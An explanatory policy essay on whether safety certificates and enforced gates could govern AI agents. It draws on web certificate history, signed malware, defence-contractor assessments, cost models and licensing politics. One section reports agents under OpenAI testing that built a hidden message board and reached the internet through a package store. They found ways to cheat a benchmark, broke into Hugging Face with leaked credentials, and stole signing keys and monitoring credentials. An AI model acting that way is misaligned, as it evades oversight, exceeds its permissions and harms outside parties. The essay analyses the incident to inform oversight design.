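Google couldn't have found the forged certificate by searching for it, because the attackers showed it only to their victims. Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers published as a technical standard in 2013, makes such certificates visible:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends it to several public logs.
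2. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate, usually within a day.
3. The website presents these promises along with its certificate, and the browser rejects the certificate if there are too few.
4. Domain owners, or companies working for them, watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

Chrome introduced the logging requirement in stages. In 2015, it applied only to certificates for which a CA had checked the company's identity more thoroughly than usual. That September, Google found in the logs that Symantec, one of the largest CAs, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Chrome then required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016, and extended the rule to every CA for certificates issued after April 2018. Apple followed later that year.

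Browser makers could also use the logs as evidence for dropping a CA. After further failures at Symantec, Google announced in 2017 that Chrome would stop accepting Symantec's existing certificates in stages, ending in October 2018. Symantec sold its certificate business. In 2024, Google said that Chrome would reject new certificates from Entrust, another established CA that had repeatedly failed to follow the rules. Entrust's existing certificates continued to work until they expired. In both cases, customers had time to find another CA.

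An HTTPS certificate confirms that its holder controls a domain, but it doesn't show that the website is honest. PhishLabs, a security company, found that 25% of phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, used HTTPS in the third quarter of 2017, and 83% did by early 2021. The certificates were correct, because the fraudsters did control the domains they had registered.

Many people thought the browser's padlock symbol meant more than this. In Google's research, only 11% of participants understood exactly what it meant, and Chrome replaced it with a neutral symbol in 2023. Safety certificates could cause the same confusion. A supplier who sees a "certified" badge on the wholesaler's invoice agent may assume that nobody can trick the agent, even though it failed eight of its 400 tests.

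### Signed malware on Windows and the Mac

*Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) studied how criminals abuse software signatures on Windows. It found 325 signed malware samples, of which 189 had valid signatures. The valid signatures came from 111 certificates. Most of these belonged to legitimate companies whose keys criminals had apparently stolen, and criminals had obtained others by impersonating real companies. The other 136 signatures were malformed. A signature copied from an honest program onto malware isn't valid, but it still made some antivirus programs miss the malware.

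CAs had revoked only 27 of the 111 certificates. Even revocation doesn't always stop the malware. Signed programs often carry a trusted timestamp so that they keep working after the publisher's certificate expires. If a CA revokes a certificate from a certain date, the signatures on malware with an earlier timestamp remain valid. Revoking everything the key signed would block that malware, but it would also block the victim company's own software.

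The study counted abuses, so it can't show what share of all malware is signed. Newer counts are much larger, partly because they come from larger collections. VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, reported in *Deception at Scale* (2022) that since January 2021 it had received more than a million signed files it considered suspicious, and 87% of them had valid signatures.

Criminals can also buy certificates. In 2018, the security company Recorded Future found sellers asking $299 for an ordinary one and $1,599 for one with stricter identity checks. Since June 2023, industry rules have required publishers to keep their signing keys in secure hardware, which makes keys harder to steal but doesn't stop impersonation. If a safety certificate for a payment agent were as easy to buy, one false payment of €5,000 would more than cover the price.

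Windows has stricter rules for drivers, which are programs that can run inside the core of the operating system. New drivers generally need Microsoft's signature. In 2023, the security company Sophos reported 133 malicious drivers with valid signatures, and Microsoft had signed 100 of them. Microsoft revoked the signatures and suspended the developers' accounts.

In August 2020, researchers found that Apple had notarised a known kind of Mac adware. Apple withdrew its approval on 28 August, but two days later the attackers had new versions that Apple had also notarised. The CrashStealer case in 2026 was a similar failure. Apple can still limit the damage by withdrawing approval once somebody reports a bad app.

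An easy override also weakens the check. For years, Mac users could open an app that had failed Apple's check by holding down the Control key, and some malware came with instructions to do this. Apple removed the shortcut in 2024, so users now have to change a setting first.

### Outside assessment for defence contractors

The US Defense Department has about 200,000 contractors, and many of them hold sensitive information on their computers. It relied on their own statements that they protected it until an inspector general's report in 2019 found that they weren't doing so consistently. In 2020 the department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, describes. The programme has three levels:

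| Level | Information the company handles | Requirements | Who assesses the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information, such as some technical drawings | 110 | An accredited outside assessor if the information is defence-related, otherwise the company, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical information of this kind | 134 | The department, every three years |

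The department planned to introduce these requirements over three years. Self-assessments became a condition of new contracts in November 2025, and the outside assessments were due to start on 10 November 2026.

Contractors report their level 2 self-assessments as a score out of 110. Each unmet requirement subtracts one, three or five points, so scores can be negative. Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026) describes a Merrill Research survey in which the average score rose from 33 in 2025 to 51 in 2026, while companies became less confident that their scores were accurate. CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to contractors, paid for the survey. A score of 51 means a company fails at least 12 of the 110 requirements by its own account, although the department has imposed them since 2016.

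Court settlements show how wrong a self-reported score can be. MORSE Corp claimed a score of 104 when its actual score was −142, and paid $4.6 million to settle, according to DTC's *Your SPRS Score Is a First Impression* (2026), a blog post by a company in the same business as CyberSheath. On 3 November 2026, the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, partly over allegedly inaccurate assessments. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that a contractor can face such a case even if the government doesn't allege a data breach. Because prosecutors choose which companies to pursue, these cases are weak evidence about the average contractor.

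There is also some evidence that outside assessors find problems that companies miss. In a contractor survey reported by MeriTalk, 63% of companies that had been through an outside assessment said they passed the first time. The others presumably thought they were ready, and nearly all the assessed companies had hired help to prepare. Companies that volunteered before the deadline were probably better prepared than most.

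### The suspension of July 2026

On 13 July 2026, four months before the outside assessments were due to become compulsory, the department (which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War) suspended them. Its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), says that the costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work.

The department also cited Small Business Administration estimates that each certification costs a small business $593,800 with an outside assessor, or about $388,600 if the company is allowed to assess itself, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. If the two groups of companies are comparable, removing the outside assessor would leave about two-thirds of the cost. The department's own earlier estimates, of $4,042 to $117,768, covered only the assessment. In November, the chief executive of a company with five employees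 told Congress it had received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, assessment and repairs, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

The other problem was a shortage of assessors. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported in May that there were around 100, while experts said thousands were needed. If a quarter of the department's contractors needed an outside assessment every three years, each of 100 assessors would have to complete more than three a week. GAO had found in March that the department had no documented plan for a shortage, and warned that frequent waivers could undermine the programme.

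As well as postponing the deadline, the suspension bars programme offices from requiring outside certification and makes them remove the requirement from existing calls for bids, according to National Law Review's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II Implementation and Seeks Industry Input* (2026). Self-assessment and the underlying security duties remain. By late October, a task force had proposed several short- and medium-term steps, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported, but the pause was still in force at the hearing on 18 November. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said that "compliance doesn't equal security" because an assessment describes a single moment, but the self-assessments the department has kept have the same limitation.

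Some large companies kept pressing for certification without the government. In a survey by Redspin, a company that performs these assessments, 78% of contractors had continued working towards certification or already had it. Only 11% of subcontractors said the main contractors they worked for had paused the requirement, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026). However, most subcontractors had heard nothing from their main contractors, which may partly explain the low figure.

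CMMC's compulsory phase never began, so the program provides no evidence on whether compulsory outside assessment reduces break-ins. Its history shows that a government can abandon a requirement at the last moment if it sets the deadline before enough assessors exist.

### Could the same thing work for AI agents?

*A Framework for Execution-Time AI Governance*, a proposal on the EU discussion site Futurium, argues that checks at the moment of action could do for AI what HTTPS did for the web. Like the broker that holds the wholesaler's bank password, a separate system would let an agent's output take effect only after confirming that approved software was running and that the purpose and circumstances met the rules.

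The DigiNotar breach contradicts the proposal's claim that HTTPS "made trust unnecessary by replacing it with cryptographic proof". Browsers in Iran checked the forged certificate as designed, and most users got no warning because the browsers trusted a CA that had lost control of its systems. The proposed gate would also depend on people, since someone has to write the rules and decide which software to approve.

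The larger difference is in what the certifier has to find out.

| | Web certificate | Safety certificate for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the applicant control this domain now? | Will this agent behave acceptably in future? |
| Cost of an answer | Seconds of computer time | Days or weeks of testing |
| If two competent certifiers check | They should agree | They may disagree about the tests or the pass mark |
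| Who can spot a wrong certificate | The domain's real owner | Often nobody, until the agent does harm |

Some facts about an agent are nearly as easy to check as control of a domain. Software can confirm that the agent matches its manifest, that its certificate hasn't expired and that a payment goes to a supplier's registered account. The HTTPS comparison holds reasonably well for these checks, but not for the proposal's requirement that the software belong to an "approved behavioral class", because approving one means predicting how an agent will act.

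HTTPS also spread because a few browser makers control how most people reach most websites. Banks have similar control over AI agents that make payments, and cloud companies over many other agents, but nobody has it over all of them. A bank that refused all uncertified agents today would turn away nearly all agents. It could start with a mild penalty, as Chrome did, perhaps by lowering the payment limit for uncertified agents, and become stricter as certificates became cheaper.

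Public logs would also help, but less than they do on the web. They can expose forged certificates, but they would have to record later incidents to expose tests that were too easy. If two certifiers had each approved 200 similar agents, and two of the first certifier's agents had paid thieves compared with twelve of the second's, the difference would be unlikely to be luck. The bank would have good reason to drop the second certifier.

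That threat works only if competent competitors have the spare capacity to take on the certifier's customers. Browser makers could drop Symantec because other CAs could issue the same kind of certificate within minutes. If only two or three organisations can test an agent properly, and each has a queue of several months, a bank would probably keep accepting a poor certifier's signatures.

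## What enforced gating gains and what it costs

A government that makes safety certificates compulsory will probably stop more unsafe agents than a voluntary scheme does, but it will also block more good ones. A simple formula gives the number of unsafe agents that a scheme stops:

S = U × c × d × b

Here U is the number of unsafe agents that companies try to deploy, c is the share of them that the scheme covers, d is the share of those covered that the tests detect, and b is the share of refusals after which the agent stays off.

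### A thousand invented agents

Suppose companies want to deploy 1,000 agents, of which 50 are unsafe, and the tests detect 80% of unsafe agents but wrongly fail 5% of safe ones. A voluntary scheme tests 30% of the unsafe agents and 60% of the safe ones, because careful companies are more likely to volunteer. Companies heed 70% of its refusals. An enforced scheme tests 90% of each group, and companies can't deploy any agent it refuses.

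| | Voluntary | Enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe agents covered | 15 | 45 |
| Unsafe agents detected | 12 | 36 |
| Unsafe agents stopped | 8 | 36 |
| Unsafe agents that run anyway | 42 | 14 |
| Safe agents wrongly stopped | 20 | 43 |

Enforcement stops about four times as many unsafe agents, and all of the gain comes from coverage and binding force. Detection stays at 80% because a law doesn't improve the tests. If the tests detected only 40% of unsafe agents, the share of planted faults that structured tests exposed in Tuan and Sanyal's pilot, the enforced scheme would stop 18 unsafe agents and the voluntary one about four.

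Of the 14 unsafe agents that still run under the enforced scheme, nine have a valid certificate and five are outside the scheme. Perfect tests would stop the nine, while complete coverage would stop only four of the five.

A law could require companies to show testers the model's weights and the agent's logs, which would help with detection. But it would also apply to companies that never wanted the tests, and they have more reason to train an agent to pass them without making it safer.

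Whether enforcement is worth the money depends on how much damage an unsafe agent does. If each wrong refusal costs a company €10,000, the 23 extra ones cost about €230,000. Testing 315 more agents at €5,000 each adds about €1.6 million. Since the enforced scheme stops about 28 more unsafe agents, it pays for itself if each would have done at least €65,000 of damage. The wholesaler's invoice agent could lose that much in 13 false payments, but an agent that only sorts the mailbox probably couldn't. If only five of the 1,000 agents were unsafe, the break-even figure would rise to about €630,000.

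### Agents outside the scheme

Enforced gating would be hard to extend to 90% of unsafe agents in practice. Someone who builds an agent to forge invoices won't apply for a certificate, and anyone can avoid the platforms that check for one by downloading an open-weight model and running it on a private machine.

The agents outside the scheme may also be the most harmful. If the five in the example each did ten times as much damage as each of the others, they would cause more than half of the total. The enforced scheme would still stop 72% of unsafe agents, but it would prevent only 38% of the damage.

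An operator can also rent a server in a country that has no such law. A bank can still demand a certificate when a foreign agent sends it a payment order, so checking actions covers some agents that a check at startup misses. The bank's check doesn't help against an agent that breaks into its computers, because that agent never sends a request for the bank to approve.

Lawmakers also limit coverage on purpose. In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) recommends rules only for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These limits spare small companies, but Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that lawmakers may then need a threshold based on what a model can do.

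Developers' own use of their models is another gap. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that AI companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before releasing them publicly. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

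In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from agents running on a research model that the company never intended to release.

OpenAI kept these agents in sandboxes without internet access, but let them install software through Artifactory, a package store on its own network. In May, an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file, and the store gradually became a message board. Agents also found a way to make Artifactory send requests to the internet for them. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. A security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*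 (2026). In early July, OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory after an outage, which wiped the message board, but the agents had set up a new one by 8 July.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

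Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheat. OpenAI says its scoring program didn't check how an agent had obtained the code, so this work gained the agents nothing.

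While looking for answers online, one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that people had accidentally made public. On 11 July, agents used these and previously unknown security flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. Axios reports that they ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

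A gate at release would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI wasn't releasing the research model. A certificate for GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model that OpenAI launched publicly that week, wouldn't have helped either. Sol also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset. But the agents in the test ran without the product's system prompt and safeguards, so they wouldn't have matched the certificate's manifest. The certificate could still have been accurate for the product. OpenAI later found that adding ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

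The agents also stole the kind of secrets that a gate depends on. On 13 July they obtained Artifactory's signing key and used it to forge administrator credentials. According to Axios, they also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. If a certifier had kept its private key on the same network, the agents might have been able to sign their own certificates.

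### Gates inside a laboratory

A laboratory could put a gate at the start of each training run or test. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test agents. According to National Law Review, the agencies advise doing a structured risk assessment before a run and starting only when the organisation's leaders accept the risk. One assessment can cover several runs. After an incident, the organisation should confirm that its monitoring and shutdown controls work before it restarts, for example by replaying the incident to see if the new controls would catch it. A gate built on these practices would resemble self-certification, because the laboratory itself would assess and accept the risk.

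A program could easily check some conditions, such as whether a run is being monitored. OpenAI has software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it hadn't used it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. A verifier could enforce this by refusing to start any run without a working monitor.

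OpenAI also expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule fails closed, and if it had applied to the alert of 27 June, staff would have had to pause the evaluation two weeks before the break-in.

The EU's AI Act generally doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks this exemption ends once a system is deployed, even if only inside the company, but is less certain about general-purpose models. The agents in the Hugging Face case were still in testing, so a similar test in Europe would probably be exempt even under that reading. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues that testing at deployment has several weaknesses and that policymakers should consider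 rules that apply before development begins.

Requiring an outside certifier to approve every experiment would be very slow and would force a laboratory to show its unreleased work to more people. A more practical rule would cover only runs that combine a highly capable model with tools, and would let outside inspectors check the records afterwards.

### Delay, fees and outages

The government asked to assess GPT-5.6 before its public launch, which delayed the launch by 13 days. A delay that short is reasonable if the government used it to look for serious dangers, but outsiders can't tell whether it did. Delays also affect people who would use a new model to repair software before criminals attack it.

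A deadline for government evaluations limits the delay but weakens the gate. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, makes this criticism of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. Under the proposal, a government centre would have to evaluate powerful models before release, but it couldn't block them, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the gate would constrain developers only as far as the centre had the capacity to evaluate their models. In the example of 1,000 agents, even an enforced scheme that could block agents that failed would stop 18 unsafe agents instead of 36 if it finished only half its tests in time.

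Fixed fees favour large companies. A €50,000 certificate costs 5% of yearly revenue for a company with revenue of €1 million, but only 0.005% for one with €1 billion. Charter fees would fund Jayapal's charter authority, according to Broadband Breakfast, so the size of those fees would matter a lot to small companies. Fees in proportion to revenue would be fairer. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from government funding or a common industry fund, mainly to keep them independent, and this could also reduce what small developers pay.

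Outages become more serious when everyone uses the same verification service. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If each company has its own verifier, these outages happen at different times, so a supplier whose customer can't pay today will usually still be paid by others. If the law makes every bank use one national service, an outage stops all the agents at once. Banks can reduce this risk by keeping local copies of the list of accepted certifiers and checking signatures themselves.

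### False confidence

In the example, the enforced scheme approves about 821 of the 900 agents it covers. Nine of these (1.1%) are unsafe, compared with 5% of agents before testing. The certificate is useful evidence, but companies may trust it too much. If they raised every certified agent's payment limit fivefold, and losses rose in proportion, the expected loss per certified agent would be slightly higher than with no gate.

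Liability can discourage this. Anthropic recommends that compliance with a federal scheme not give a developer immunity or a presumption in its favour if someone sues. The wholesaler would still have a reason to check its agent's payments, because a certificate wouldn't protect it in court.

### Control over the signing keys

Whoever controls the list of accepted certifiers can decide which agents run. Critics raised similar concerns in the early 2000s about trusted computing, which used built-in secret keys and remote attestation on ordinary computers. Free software campaigner Richard Stallman called it "treacherous computing" because the computer enforces other people's rules against its owner.

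Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, warned that whoever controlled such a system would gain enormous power. If a court found a document defamatory, for example, it could order the maker of the word processor to delete the document from people's computers. Anderson also expected companies to use the technology to keep their customers. A law firm with protected documents from a thousand clients might need each client's permission to switch word processors.

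These objections apply to agents too. A government that can revoke certificates can use that power against an agent that helps a newspaper investigate ministers, as well as one that pays thieves. A certifier with close ties to one developer could delay certificates for that developer's rivals. If a certifier goes out of business, its customers' agents stop when their certificates expire, much as some people lost access to music they had bought when the seller shut down its servers. Online revocation checks can also reveal which agents a company runs and when.

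The objections are stronger against licensed chips than against a bank's own check. If the bank refuses uncertified agents, the wholesaler can still run the agent for other work, change banks or have a clerk make the payments. The owner of a chip that has stopped working has none of these options.

Some critics of trusted computing proposed an "owner override", which would let someone at the machine bypass its restrictions and even make it misreport what software was running. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the technology, refused because outsiders could then no longer rely on any report. A weaker override would suit agents better. The wholesaler could always start an uncertified agent, but the hardware would truthfully report what was running, and the bank could refuse the agent's orders.

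Control over powerful models is already a political issue in the United States. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the export order against Anthropic and the restricted launch of GPT-5.6 together amount to licensing without a law. In its hypothetical examples, a president secretly gives one party's campaign early access to a new model, or holds back a model that competes with a company in which his family has invested. The centre accepts that the order may have been legitimate and that a president may need power to restrict a model temporarily, but it wants Congress to require disclosure and court review of any such restriction, and possibly to give itself the power to overturn one.

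Anthropic proposes several limits on a regulator's power:

- The regulator could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an independent finding of significant catastrophic risk. It couldn't act on its own assessment of the risk.
- As under Anthropic's later draft bill, it would have to go to court. In an emergency it might act first, but its order would lapse if a court didn't uphold it within a set time.
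- It would have to hold models with equal abilities to the same standard.
- Developers could challenge its actions in a fast court procedure.

The list of violations is the most useful of these limits for a cryptographic gate. The law could require every revocation to include a signed reason from the list, and verifiers could ignore any revocation without one. A public log of the reasons would let journalists and courts check whether a regulator treated a critic differently. A dishonest regulator could still sign a false reason, so operators would also need the right to appeal.

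Appeals let some unsafe agents through. Suppose every operator whose agent fails can have a second, independent certifier repeat the tests, and a pass overturns the refusal. Wrong refusals in the enforced scheme would fall from 43 to about two. But a fifth of the 36 unsafe agents would pass the second test, so the scheme would stop only 29. For most business agents, this tradeoff looks worthwhile. For an agent that could cause a disaster, a third certifier should decide when the first two disagree.

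### Who supports licensing and who opposes it

Jayapal, who wants every AI company to "obtain a public charter", is among the clearest supporters of licensing. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lina Khan, former head of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed her proposal by comparing AI companies with banks, nuclear operators and drug makers, which must all accept conditions set by the public before they can operate. The comparison is fair in principle, but drug regulators can rely on trials that measure the outcome they care about. Tests of AI agents are much weaker evidence of how an agent will behave in use.

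Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to go further than licensing. In September they announced a bill that would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying "superintelligence", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Their definition includes systems that match human cognitive performance as well as those that exceed it.

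President Trump is the most powerful opponent. In his June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), he attributed America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". In September, after several AI executives called for slower development, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation.

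The order's ban on licensing only prevents officials from reading the section on voluntary testing as permission to create a licence. Another section preserves agencies' powers under other laws, which would include export control. This may explain how the Commerce Department could require a licence for Anthropic's models ten days later without formally breaking the order.

Some in the industry opposed even the voluntary version. The Washington Times (2026) reported that others said Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had opposed a draft of the order, while OpenAI reportedly supported it. According to WLRN, Musk nevertheless agreed in September with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for slower development.

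Anthropic and OpenAI take positions between these groups. Anthropic writes that self-assessment "is not enough" and that there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" models that pose significant catastrophic risks. It suggests governments could start with lighter rules because the evaluators are still inexperienced. Most of its options wouldn't require a developer to get a licence for each release. OpenAI's proposal would make the evaluation compulsory but leave the decision to the developer. Both companies could benefit from rules that smaller rivals find harder to meet, although Anthropic's thresholds exempt most of those rivals. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also called for government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

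People disagree mainly about how well the tests work, how much damage a bad release could do, and who can be trusted with the power to refuse one. Those who expect a disaster may accept many wrong refusals to prevent it, but those who expect mostly minor faults or distrust the regulator will not.

Weaker rules have so far been easier to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that resembled companies' existing practices became law. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to Lau and colleagues. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would still need Republican votes.

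### Gates for some agents or some purposes

Lawmakers and companies can also choose something between a voluntary scheme and a gate for every agent. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 agents, including 30 of the 50 unsafe ones, have high-risk permissions, such as making payments or prescribing drugs. Separately, suppose government bodies and their suppliers buy 200 agents, ten of them unsafe.

| Design | Agents tested | Unsafe agents stopped | Safe agents stopped |
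|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary scheme | 585 | 8 | 20 |
| Compulsory for all, with 90% coverage | 900 | 36 | 43 |
| Compulsory only for high-risk permissions, with 90% coverage | 180 | 22 | 8 |
| Condition of government purchases | 200 | 8 | 10 |
| Warning that half of companies heed, with 90% coverage | 900 | 18 | 21 |

Gating only high-risk permissions stops the most unsafe agents per test here. It stops 60% as many unsafe agents as the full scheme does, with a fifth of the tests. The wholesaler can also still run an untested agent to sort its mailbox. The verifier has to check an agent again when it gains a permission, as it does when the agent gains a new tool. A broker that holds the bank password can do this check.

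A condition on government purchases stops as many unsafe agents as the voluntary scheme and makes half as many wrong refusals. It needs no new law if agencies can set the condition under their existing powers. Liu attributes the smooth adoption of NIST's cybersecurity framework partly to officials who were already in place. Each federal agency had someone responsible for security and an inspector who audited it every year. Agencies could have the same people check AI agents' certificates. The condition wouldn't reach criminals or most private companies, because they don't sell to the government.

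Insurance could reach more private companies. Suppose an insurer charges the wholesaler €20,000 a year to cover losses from an uncertified agent and €5,000 for a certified one. A certificate that costs €10,000 a year would save the wholesaler €5,000 a year. The insurer also has a good reason to reject lenient certifiers because it pays the claims, unlike an auditor whose client wants to pass. National Law Review predicts that insurers' questionnaires will use the federal agencies' new definition of an incident in which an agent exceeds its limits without instructions to do so. But an insurer has little reason to worry about damage above the maximum it has agreed to pay, so insurance works poorly for catastrophes.

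A warning is useful mainly as a first stage, as it was in browsers. For a year, the verifier could let every agent start but warn companies about those it would have refused. Testers could investigate those cases and fix tests that fail too many good agents before refusals become binding. Companies would also have time to find a certifier. However, warnings would give little protection during that year, because the companies most likely to ignore them may be the ones with the worst agents.

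Conditional approval replaces a refusal with tighter limits. An invoice agent that narrowly fails its tests might start with a limit of €500 per payment instead of €5,000, and get the higher limit after three months without a serious error. If the full scheme did this for every agent that failed, and the lower limit cut losses by 90%, the 36 unsafe agents would do as much damage as three or four unrestricted ones. In return, the 43 safe agents could do at least some of their work. This seems reasonable for payments, where a lower limit directly reduces the loss. It wouldn't work for an agent that could help someone make a biological weapon, because a single success could be enough.
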